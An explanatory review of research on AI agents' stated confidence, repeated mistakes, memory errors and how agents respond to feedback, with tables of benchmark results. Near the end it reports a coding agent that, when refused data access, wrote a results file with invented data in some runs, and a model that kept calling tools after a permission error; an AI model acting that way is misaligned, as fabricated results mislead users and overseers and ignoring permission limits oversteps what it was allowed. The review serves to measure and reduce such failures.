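ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, trains the stated confidence without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and the software reads the probability it assigns to every possible confidence number before it writes one. If the options are 0 to N and the model gives option i a probability of pᵢ, the loss is

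p₀(y − 0)² + p₁(y − 1/N)² + … + p_N(y − 1)².

The loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it picked its stated confidence at random, using the probabilities it assigns to each possible number. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to saying 90% and 0.2 to saying 50%. The loss is then 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.698 if the answer is wrong, and 0.058 if it is right.

ConfTuner uses every confidence option in every training example, so the model doesn't have to produce a low number before ConfTuner can train on it. But the adjustment to an unlikely option is still proportional to that option's probability, as in Wang and colleagues' formula.

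Training with ConfTuner took only four minutes on four graphics processors, using 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues also trained the Llama model to judge GPT-4o's answers. Averaged over five question sets, the Llama model's ratings had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own confidence, and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59. In another test, a model revised only the answers it had rated below 50%. Accuracy improved more with ConfTuner's ratings, because the other methods more often gave low ratings to correct answers, which the model then changed to wrong ones.

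### Training each step on the outcome of the run

An agent needs to predict whether its whole run will succeed, which is harder to train than confidence in a single answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) gives each step a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the confidence stated at that step and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. In a failed run, a stated confidence of 80% earns 0.36 and one of 20% earns 0.96.

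The study first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (online shopping). The table gives AUROC over all steps.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length alone | Trained confidence, adjusted for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
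| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training helped in every environment, but in ALFWorld and TextWorld a formula based only on step number and output length did better than the trained confidence. The last column shows that training added information beyond those two inputs, most clearly in WebShop, although the test there included only about 20 successful steps.

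Six reward formulas gave similar AUROCs in WebShop, between 0.82 and 0.88. The choice of formula may still matter for calibration, because one of them, the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rewards exaggerated probabilities, and AUROC doesn't measure exaggeration.

#### Comparing the Brier scores with the base rate

The study then trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. It tested four variants of the Brier reward, each with a small bonus that discourages extreme probabilities or encourages varied ones. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the task success rate stayed near 20%.

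The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, and the agents' mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. However, only about 5% of the steps belonged to successful runs, so an agent that always stated that base rate would score in the same range.

The first three steps give a fairer test, since nearly every run reaches them and about 20% of them lead to success. On these steps, the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for a constant forecast. The best variant beat the constant forecast by 10% to 15%, and the worst roughly matched it. The two variants with the lowest ECE over all steps were underconfident on these early steps, stating a probability of about 10% when the success rate was nearly twice that.

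#### Hard tasks rather than failing attempts

Discrimination improved over the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of those steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The agent mainly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. Before training, its most likely first stated probability was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks in a probe. Training raised first-step AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Within-task AUROC, which compares attempts at the same task, did not measurably improve.

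The training method helps explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward favours lower confidence at every step of all six, including the first. From these attempts, the agent learns that the task is hard, but not how a failing attempt differs from a successful one.

The benefit of training therefore depends on when a team uses the stated confidence. After a few steps, the untrained agent could already rank tasks well. If a team attempted only the half of tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate would be about 35% or 36% with or without training. Training would help more if the team had to decide at the first step.

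### Where inflated confidence arises in the network

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied what produces these persistently high numbers in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Models like these pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block that transforms the information at each position.

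The models answered factual questions and then stated their confidence in a separate reply. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the transcript with the correct one and asked for the confidence again. They selected the cases in which confidence dropped sharply, then traced which connections in the network accounted for the drop.

Most of the models' preference for high confidence numbers over low ones passed through a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. Many of the same components appeared for all three question sets, which suggests that the preference is general rather than specific to one kind of question.

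To find out why confidence fell when the answer became correct, Zhao and colleagues substituted other answers in Qwen. When the model had wrongly given a person's occupation as "architect", they tried another wrong occupation, "priest", and an unrelated phrase, "board game". Across such cases, confidence fell about as much as it did for correct answers. These components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model itself has answered, whether or not it is right.

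To reduce the inflation, Zhao and colleagues measured the average difference in the top ten components' activity between the original and altered transcripts. They subtracted part of that difference whenever the model stated its confidence. This technique, called steering, doesn't change the answer because the model has already written it. The table compares steering's best results with those of Platt scaling, the two-parameter recalibration formula.

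| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE with best steering | ECE with Platt scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling did better than steering in all four comparisons, even though the setup favored steering. Zhao and colleagues tested Platt scaling on new answers but chose the best steering strength using the same answers they scored. They present steering as evidence about the mechanism rather than as a better calibration method.

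Strong steering may also remove useful information. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stated probabilities probably moved closer to the average success rate but separated right from wrong answers less well. AUROC would measure that separation directly, but the study measured only ECE and the Brier score.

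### New tasks and larger models

Both RLCR and ConfTuner improved calibration on kinds of questions that were not in their training data. All the models below were trained on HotpotQA. RLCR was tested on six new question sets and ConfTuner on four, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| Method and model | HotpotQA ECE, before and after | ECE on new tasks, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
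| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| RLCR, OLMo-2-7B | 0.79 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.20 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.23 | 0.28 → 0.17 |
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

Calibration error on new tasks often remains large, and an average across tasks can hide big differences between them. Damani and colleagues' models were right about 90% of the time on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The model trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated on that test.

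Training can also reduce accuracy on new tasks. When Damani and colleagues added a short round of imitation training before RLCR on mathematics, accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

There is much less evidence on transfer for agents. The study of step confidence trained a separate agent for each environment, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained on household chores would state better probabilities while shopping. Live training in TextWorld raised within-task AUROC over the first three steps from 0.48 to 0.51, which is about chance, and a control without the calibration reward reached 0.52. In live WebShop runs, the agents succeeded less than 2% of the time, too rarely to measure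 any gain within tasks.

The largest model in these training experiments was Qwen2.5-14B. In live ALFWorld runs, its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.016 to 0.073, so it may not have improved. Steering also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on PopQA from 0.65 to 0.07. Current frontier agents succeed on many more tasks than these models, so their stated confidence may respond differently to the same training.

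## Counting mistakes that return after correction

To count the mistakes an agent repeats after correction, a team needs a rule for deciding when two mistakes are the same. It also needs to know how many chances the agent had to repeat each one.

### When two mistakes count as the same

Suppose someone corrects the agent for using the server's time zone in the delivery-date function. Here is how four common matching rules would classify three later mistakes:

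| Later mistake | Same task, same wrong output | Same action on the same object | Same error type | Similar description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The delivery function uses the server's time zone again, but the test now checks a different date | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The invoicing code uses the server's time zone | no | no | yes | probably |
| The invoice swaps the day and the month | no | no | only if the type is as broad as "date error" | possibly |

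Most people would call the invoicing bug a repeat, but the two strictest rules don't count it as one. The looser rules do, but they may also count the swapped day and month, which is unrelated to time zones.

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest rule. Two wrong answers to a mathematics problem match if the final answers are the same, and two wrong programs match if they produce identical test feedback. Software can apply this rule without any judgement, but the rule can also match two programs with different bugs if both print the same wrong output.

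*MemArbiter* (2026) measures repeated actions in two ways. One measure counts identical actions in a row, and the other counts any action that the agent has already taken after seeing the same thing earlier in the run. The second can detect an agent that repeats a sequence of different actions, which the first would miss. Neither requires the earlier action to have been a mistake, so both can include harmless repetition. Duan and colleagues matched errors by type when they compared recoveries within a run, which requires people or models to label every error first.

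#### Similar descriptions in a 500-task run

In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 500 tasks from Formula, a financial-reasoning benchmark, while it kept adapting from its failures. The agent failed 142 tasks. For each failure, the researchers used a language model to convert a description of the error and a diagnosis of its cause into a list of numbers representing the text's meaning. Two failures matched if the cosine similarity between their lists was above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. By this rule, the loosest of those compared here, 115 of the 142 failures (81.0%) had at least one matching failure later in the run.

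This shows that similar failures continued despite the adaptation, but the 81% figure is not very remarkable. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often two unrelated failures would pass the threshold. Most of the 142 have dozens of later failures to match, so if any two failures had a 3.7% chance of matching, whatever their causes, 81% of the 142 would have a later match.

Chance matches at that rate can't explain the whole result. Even the first failure, which has the most later failures to match, would average only about five matches, but 17 failures (12%) had at least 20, so some failures clearly cluster. The agent may have kept making the same mistake, or many tasks may involve the same formula and so produce similar descriptions. People could tell these explanations apart by reading a sample of matched and unmatched pairs without knowing which were which.

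### Dividing by the chances to repeat

The 81% is the share of failures that had a later match. A repeat rate answers a different question, namely how often the agent repeats a mistake when it has the chance:

repeat rate = number of repeats ÷ number of later chances to repeat a recorded mistake.

Every later task that converts a time to a date is a chance for the time-zone mistake to return, but a task that corrects spelling is not. The team has to identify these chances from the tasks before looking at the results, because searching through failures would miss every time the agent got the time zone right.

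Raw counts of returning mistakes tend to rise over correction cycles even if the agent doesn't get worse. Suppose an agent makes ten new mistakes per cycle, and someone corrects and records every one. If each recorded mistake has one chance to return in every later cycle, ten can return in the second cycle and twenty in the third.

| Cycle | Chances to repeat | Steady agent: repeats | Steady agent: rate | Improving agent: repeats | Improving agent: rate |
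| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 3 | 30% |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 5 | 17% |
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 6 | 15% |

The steady agent's repeats quadruple because the list of recorded mistakes has grown. The improving agent's repeats double while its repeat rate halves.

Dividing repeats by all failures doesn't solve the problem. For the steady agent, that share rises from 2 of 12 failures in the second cycle to 8 of 18 in the fifth. It would rise faster if the agent stopped making new mistakes, since every remaining failure would then be a repeat.

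Chen and colleagues show how high this share can be without any correction. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, attempted each problem 24 times with no memory of earlier attempts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 46% of Qwen's wrong answers and 47% of Olmo's repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, the figures were 77% and 78%. These percentages would probably rise with more attempts, because later attempts have more earlier answers to match.

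#### A low rate from an agent that rarely gets that far

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, measure an "error recurrence rate" in simulated homes. The model receives a record of earlier events, such as a failed attempt to open a locked drawer, and then has up to eight actions to complete a new task. The score for one episode is

min(1, E ÷ max(1, K)),

where E is the number of recurrences and K is the number of decisions that depend on memory. The rate is the average over episodes. K is 1 in every episode of the released benchmark, so the formula reduces to the share of episodes with at least one recurrence. Trying the same locked drawer twice counts once.

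If the record shows a failed action, a recurrence means that the model repeats that action on the same object. If the record shows an object being moved, a recurrence means that the model goes first to the old location, even though the record contains no mistake. The measure is therefore broader than a count of repeated errors, because it covers mistakes that the model could have avoided by using the record. When the record does contain a mistake, the model didn't make it.

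Gemini 3 Flash had an average recurrence rate of 21.3% and completed 64.2% of tasks, while GPT-5.4-mini had a rate of 38.8% and completed 35.3%. But a model that repeats fewer mistakes can also complete fewer tasks. On tasks about earlier failed actions, InternVL3-8B repeated the failed action in 10.3% of episodes and completed only 5.3% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash repeated it in 14.1% and completed 60.5%.

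The denominator may explain this, because it includes every episode, even those in which the model never got close enough to a container to choose the wrong one. Actions that fail to execute also don't count as recurrences. If InternVL reached the choice in only a fifth of its episodes, a rate of 10.3% would mean it chose wrongly in about half of those. Dividing by the episodes in which the model reached the choice would give a fairer comparison.

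### Fewer repeats without as many more right answers

An agent that avoids an old mistake may still make a new one, so Chen and colleagues report a fix rate alongside the repeat rate. After each wrong answer, they check whether the next attempt is right (a fix), gives the same wrong answer (a repeat), or is wrong in some other way.

They compared two versions of the next attempt. In both, the model saw its previous answer. One version added feedback, which was the test results for code and a simple right-or-wrong verdict for mathematics. The other only told the model to check its work. These are averages over two models and three sets of problems:

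| What the model saw | Same wrong answer | Wrong in another way | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its previous answer | 63% | 19% | 19% |
| Its previous answer and feedback | 36% | 26% | 38% |

Feedback lowered the repeat rate by 27 points and raised the fix rate by 19. In the other 7 points or so, the model gave a different wrong answer. In another comparison, the model saw the feedback but not its previous answer. This lowered the repeat rate from 35% to 19%, but raised the fix rate only from 40% to 43%. A team that tracked only repeats would greatly overestimate this improvement.

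*LiveClawBench* (2026) has a similar limitation. It defines "recovery quality" as the share of errors after which the agent changes the failed call or switches to another tool, whether or not the new call works.

Averages can also hide how repeats are distributed across problems. With feedback, Qwen's repeat rate on MBPP+ was 36.5% when each problem counted equally and 55.4% when each attempt did. The second figure is probably higher mainly because problems the model keeps failing give it many more chances to repeat a mistake, though the two calculations also cover slightly different sets of problems.

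Chen and colleagues also compared these repeats with chance, measured by independent attempts at the same problems. After a wrong answer on MATH-500, Qwen gave the same wrong answer again 60.9% of the time, even with feedback, compared with 16.6% of its independent attempts. Feedback reduced repeats compared with showing the old answer alone, but the repeat rate was still above the independent rate in five of the six combinations of model and problem set. The exception was Olmo on MBPP+, where the repeat rate was 36.4% and the independent rate was 38.2%.

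### Why one later success proves little

Suppose an agent succeeds on a certain kind of task half the time and never learns anything. If a team corrects it after each of 100 failures and gives it each task again, it will succeed on about 50, and those corrections will look effective. It will succeed on about 25 of the 100 tasks in both of the first two retries, and on 12 or 13 in all of the first three.

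Having the agent retry a failed task several times helps to separate luck from learning, but it isn't enough, because tasks differ in difficulty. A task the agent solves on a retry is more likely to be one it can often solve, so the agent will probably succeed again even without a stored lesson. The team also needs a comparison in which the agent retries the same failed tasks the same number of times with no lesson stored.

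### Self-Direction

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues made this comparison in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (October 2026) for Self-Direction, a method that stores each lesson in a small add-on to the model's weights. Their main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B on three benchmarks: GAIA (research questions with short answers), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) and Claw-Eval (office tasks with simulated email, calendars and business software).

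In one GAIA task, the agent had to listen to a recipe for strawberry pie and list the ingredients of the filling. It dropped the words "freshly squeezed" and "pure" from two ingredients, and the checker rejected the answer. Self-Direction then worked as follows:

1. The same model reads the task, its own failed attempt and a broad reason for the failure, such as "wrong answer" or "step budget". It doesn't see the correct answer or the hidden tests.
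2. It writes up to 24 short examples of the procedure it should have followed. For the pie, these covered transcribing a recording, isolating the relevant section and checking the required format.
3. Training on these examples produces an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where A and B are much smaller matrices. Self-Direction keeps W and A fixed and trains only B, which starts at zero. The trained numbers amount to at most about 0.02% of the model's parameters.
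4. The system stores the adapter with a description of the task. After a later failure, it compares the new task's description with the stored ones and can load the adapter for the most similar task.
5. The agent tries again with the adapter. If that fails, the system removes the adapter and the original model makes one last attempt.

With its adapter, the agent listed the pie ingredients correctly. Making an adapter took about eight minutes on one graphics processor, and most of that time was spent writing the examples.

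#### The same task again

To test whether repairs last, Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had failed and gave it each one three more times. At each encounter, both Self-Direction and plain retrying had up to two attempts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Benchmark | Earlier failures | Retrying: solved at the first encounter / first two / all three | Self-Direction: solved at the first encounter / first two / all three |
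| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA | 101 | 22 / 10 / 7 | 28 / 22 / 20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44 | 12 / 6 / 6 | 13 / 9 / 7 |
| Claw-Eval | 40 | 8 / 6 / 5 | 11 / 9 / 8 |
| All | 185 | 42 / 22 / 18 | 52 / 40 / 35 |

Of Self-Direction's 52 repairs, 76.9% held at the second encounter and 67.3% held through the third. For retrying, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%. The retrying agent had stored nothing, so repairs can hold without memory. Retrying solved only 23% of the failed tasks at the first encounter, but those were mostly tasks it had a fair chance of solving anyway.

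The difference between the methods is good evidence that stored lessons made success on the same task more reliable. Memorising correct answers can't explain this difference, since the model wrote its lessons without seeing those answers. The content of the lesson also seems to matter, because on GAIA the full method repaired 27.7% of failures, while loading the least similar adapter repaired 9.6%, fewer than a plain retry did.

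The gain is uneven across benchmarks, however. GAIA accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks that Self-Direction solved all three times. On Terminal-Bench, Self-Direction solved 7 and retrying solved 6. The percentages for lasting repairs also leave out the 133 failures that Self-Direction didn't repair at the first encounter. Counting those, it solved 18.9% of the earlier failures every time, compared with 9.7% for retrying.

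Some repairs don't depend on a lesson. In the main GAIA experiment, adapters produced 21 of the 28 repairs, and the final attempt without an adapter produced the other 7.

Kansal and colleagues say that Self-Direction prevents repeated mistakes, but in normal use the original model always attempts a task first, and an adapter loads only if that attempt fails. An agent that meets the pie recipe again could therefore drop the same words before the adapter loads. The method makes the repair more dependable, but it still needs a checker to detect the failure each time.

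Kansal and colleagues also ran the whole process eight times on Terminal-Bench. The share of tasks solved in every run rose from 25.8% to 48.3%. This is weaker evidence that lessons last, because learning started over in each run and the process allowed up to three attempts per task, while the original agent had one.

#### New tasks

The evidence that lessons help with new tasks is weaker. In one experiment, the agent worked through all 165 GAIA tasks in random order and could store only three adapters. Its success rate rose from 36.4% to 52.7%, but this includes successes from the final attempt without an adapter. In the main GAIA experiment, two plain retries added 10.9 points.

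Across three versions of this experiment, the agent retried 282 failed tasks with an adapter it had learned from another task, and 41 of the retries succeeded (14.5%). In the main experiment, two plain retries repaired 18 of 101 failures (17.8%), so one would have repaired somewhat fewer. Using an adapter from another task may therefore have worked little better than a plain retry.

Individual cases look more convincing. In one, the agent had to count the revisions of a Wikipedia article. It first answered 2,610, then gave the correct answer, 2,732, when it used an adapter from an earlier task about counting a researcher's publications. Both tasks require going through every page of results before counting. But with 41 successes to choose from, some would probably look like transfer even if the adapters did nothing.

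The strongest evidence comes from a test in which the agent learned 28 adapters from easier GAIA tasks and then attempted 86 harder ones that it hadn't trained on. It failed 51 at first. The stored lessons repaired nine of these, while a plain retry repaired two. This suggests that the lessons transfer to harder tasks, although the numbers are small, and the comparison would be biased towards the lessons if the nine include any successes from the final attempt without an adapter.

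In the last test, three adapters from one category of Claw-Eval tasks fixed three of the agent's six failures in another category. There was no matching result for retrying those six tasks without the adapters. Across all 47 tasks in that category, the original agent succeeded 78.7% of the time on average but solved only 61.7% of the tasks in all three runs. Many of its failures were therefore on tasks it sometimes solved, and it could easily have solved three of the six on a retry without the adapters.

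## Why some errors survive correction

A repeat rate measures how often a mistake comes back but doesn't identify the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. The agent may have stored a wrong lesson, or its memory may contain a false claim. The agent may replace one mistake with another, or get feedback in a form it doesn't act on. A checker that shares the agent's blind spots may also approve the mistake, so nobody corrects it.

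### Wrong lessons that return after deletion

Suppose the delivery-date agent stores the overbroad rule "always use the customer's time zone", and someone deletes it after the warehouse schedule breaks. The system still has records of the runs that the rule influenced, which show the agent using the customer's time zone everywhere. The next time the system draws lessons from those records, it may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

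They compared four memory designs in simulated household chores, online shopping and school science. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, updating its memory as it worked. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. These are averages over three open models and the three environments, with a memoryless agent for comparison:

| What the memory keeps | Success after ten rounds |
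| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Lessons drawn from the runs | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary guidance written for each task | 59.9% |

Stored lessons were better than no memory, but agents with both records and lessons did worse on average than agents with records alone. The last design, which Wang and colleagues call anti-persistence, also learns whether to use the old records directly or turn them into guidance, so discarding the guidance may not explain its whole lead. In a narrower comparison that changed only whether the system kept the guidance afterwards, keeping it lowered success in all four settings. On household chores, Llama-4-Scout's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its result with no memory, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

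A stored lesson can do harm without leading to more harmful lessons, for instance by taking up room in the prompt or by not fitting the new task. To check whether harmful lessons lead to more of them, Wang and colleagues traced each lesson's "parents", the earlier lessons in the agent's context during the runs that produced it. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on those where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 points.

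This pattern fits error reproduction but can't prove it. The flags depend on outcomes, not on the lessons' content, so a flagged parent and child may contain different errors or none. A sound lesson about hard tasks can be flagged because the agent retrieves it mostly on hard tasks, as can any lesson drawn from those tasks. Three retrievals were enough for a flag, and the study doesn't report group sizes, so the 55-point gap could come from only a few lessons. A direct test would be to add a wrong lesson, delete it after some runs, and count how often the system writes it again.

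To detect when a deleted lesson has returned through earlier runs, a team needs to record which lessons the agent read before each run. It can then look for a new lesson that matches a deleted one and comes from runs in which the agent had read the deleted one. If it finds one, it has to exclude those runs as well as delete the new lesson.

Using GPT-5.5 to screen lessons before storing them had mixed results. Screening raised the lessons-only design's success rate on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened lessons to the anti-persistence design lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. A method that regularly deletes the lessons with the worst records did worse than plain lesson storage in four of six settings, though it also retrieves lessons differently.

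A wrong lesson may do little immediate damage. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with useful ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The difference between wrong lessons and none is about one task.

### False claims that stay in memory

Some agents keep a running summary instead of a collection of lessons. At every step, the model rewrites the summary using the previous version, its last action and its latest observation. A false claim in one version can therefore pass into the next, even when the observation contradicts it.

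In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed two false claims through one run. The agent's summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The new summary had the right room but still had the substance in the pot. That claim survived several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and finally disappeared, but the summary never stated that the pot was empty. The location later became wrong again.

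Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It also shows why a count of false claims can mislead. If a false claim disappears, the count falls, but the agent still has no record that the pot is empty. An empty summary would contain no false claims at all. Marking each claim as right, wrong, vague or missing after every update is a better measure. Choi and colleagues also tried several extra training objectives, some of which raised task scores, but didn't test whether the objectives reduced false claims.

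Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, measured persistence on a larger scale by planting errors in the memory of an assistant that holds long conversations about text and images. In 133 cases they replaced a fact with a plausible wrong value, which they call a distortion. The system then continued to the end of the conversation, merging old records with new ones as usual, and 80% of the distortions remained. As a control, they reordered the sentences of the same records without changing any facts.

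After a distortion, the assistant answered 45% of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2% after the control edit. It quoted the altered record as evidence in 97% of those wrong answers. The error rate was 12% when the correct fact also existed elsewhere in memory and 71% when it didn't.

A conversation may never return to the altered fact, in which case nothing contradicts it, so the 80% doesn't mean the assistant resisted correction four times out of five. The pot is the better example of a claim surviving contrary evidence. The distortions show how rarely routine updating repairs a claim by itself.

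A wrong answer can look well supported in the log because the record it quotes does contain the value. Jiang and colleagues told a model that its answer was wrong and asked it to find the cause in the full memory log. The model blamed the answering step 74% of the time, and repairs based on its diagnoses worked no better than answering again. But when they replaced each stage's output with a correct version in a smaller system, they found that 62% of the failures they could trace had begun before the answering step, when the system wrote, merged or retrieved records.

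Their repair method first checks whether the retrieved records contain the needed facts. It then searches the rest of memory, then earlier versions of the records, and finally rewrites a record from the original conversation. In one case, the researchers had changed "20–40%" in a record to "a significant amount". The model's own review found nothing wrong with the answer "a significant amount", but a separate check found that the record gave no figure, and the system recovered it from the conversation.

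Without information about which answers were wrong, the method repaired 94 of 467 wrong answers and spoiled 44 of 1,244 right ones, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. By the earlier break-even formula, it would lower accuracy if the starting accuracy were above about 85%. Jiang and colleagues discarded each repair before the next question, so they don't know whether keeping repairs would help later or cause errors to build up. The method also needs the original conversation, so it can't work in a system that saves only its latest summary.

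### A new mistake in place of the old one

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) separate the decision to change an answer from the quality of the replacement. They studied single models reviewing their own answers and groups of three copies of the same model debating over five rounds. Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, between 53% and 94% of changed answers ended up wrong. The rate at which agents changed their answers varied much more, from 1.3% to 21% in debates.

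The paper counts every changed answer as a detected error, though a model may also change its answer because of a slip or a difference in formatting. It also states that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer, but its own totals contradict this. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed 126 answers, 43 of them from wrong to right. The total number of right answers still fell by 12, so about 55 changes must have gone from right to wrong.

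The same calculation gives very different results for GPT-4.1's debates on AIME, a mathematics competition. The approximate counts exclude a small number of unreadable answers.

| Change | Self-review, GPQA Diamond | Debate, AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong to right | 43 | 68 |
| Right to wrong | about 55 | about 22 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | about 28 | about 341 |
| All changes | 126 | 431 |

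On the GPQA science questions, GPT-4.1 usually found the right answer when it changed a wrong one. The damage came from changing right answers, which the spoil rate measures. On the AIME competition problems, it mostly moved from one wrong answer to another. The 53–94% range combines these two kinds of failure, which need different remedies. Making the agent less likely to revise would protect its right answers on GPQA but do little on AIME, where it needs help finding a solution.

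A log that records only whether the agent revised its answer would make the AIME debates look productive. The log should keep both answers and both labels so that the team can fill in a table like this one. A changed answer is also a useful warning sign, since on GPQA 34% of changed answers were right, compared with 64.5% of all answers after the review. An agent that states the same confidence whether or not it has changed its answer is probably overconfident in the changed answers.

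Nilayam and colleagues didn't test a remedy, but accuracy in the AIME debates rose by 8.5 points, 6.7 of them in the first exchange, when the copies first saw each other's answers. That is a reason to limit debates to one exchange. Test results can also help, although in the earlier counts of repeated answers, they more often stopped a model from repeating its mistake than led it to a right answer.

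### Feedback that the agent doesn't act on

An agent may receive an accurate error message and still do the wrong thing. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether this depends on where the message appears. They used three kinds of failed tool call, each with a different correct response. After a temporary failure, such as an unavailable server, the agent should repeat the call. If the message identifies a bad value, the agent should correct that value. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user.

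The researchers tested six open models, each with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on 60 invented scenarios with all three kinds of error. They either left the error in the tool's reply, where it normally appears, or removed the failed call and described it in a note added to the user's earlier message. They ran each version with and without a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

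When the error was in its usual place and came without guidance, five of the six models retried after at most 37% of temporary failures, and one of them never retried. When the researchers moved the error into the note, those five almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors. Guidance in the tool's reply also helped five of the six. When the guidance was the same, the note still worked better for four models. Because the guidance tells the model what to do, these results measure whether it follows advice, not whether it can diagnose a fault.

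The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept calling tools in all 60 cases after a permission error described in the note, even when the guidance included "Do not call any tool again." When the researchers instead put the message in a new user turn after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

Removing the failed call can make a well-behaved model behave badly. In a second study, with 13 models, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permission errors when it got the ordinary message, 2% when the failed call was removed, and 100% when the call was kept and the note was placed in a new turn. For models outside the Llama family, the two kinds of note worked about equally well on average.

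Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into recorded sessions of a real coding agent. Adding a note with guidance as a new turn raised the share of correct next actions from 21% to 56% for one Qwen model and from 23% to 58% for another. They then built software that detects failed calls and adds the note automatically. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately failing tools, the software raised success on visible errors by 14 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark.

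In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access, so the only honest response was to report the problem. With the added note, the agent did so in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 7 runs and wrote a results file with invented data in 5.

In a log, this problem appears as an identical call repeated after a permission error, or as an agent giving up after a temporary one. To check whether the placement of the error message is the cause, a team can copy the session at the failure, change only where the message appears, and compare the agent's next actions. The detection software gave correct automatic advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's visible errors, and wrong advice for 4%. Advice to retry can also cause a duplicate payment if the first attempt went through before the connection failed.

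### A checker with the same blind spots

A review by the same model can fail in the same way as a test that the agent wrote for itself, because both may share the wrong assumption behind the code. How much an approval is worth depends on how often the checker approves wrong answers:

odds of being right after approval = odds before × (share of right answers approved ÷ share of wrong answers approved).

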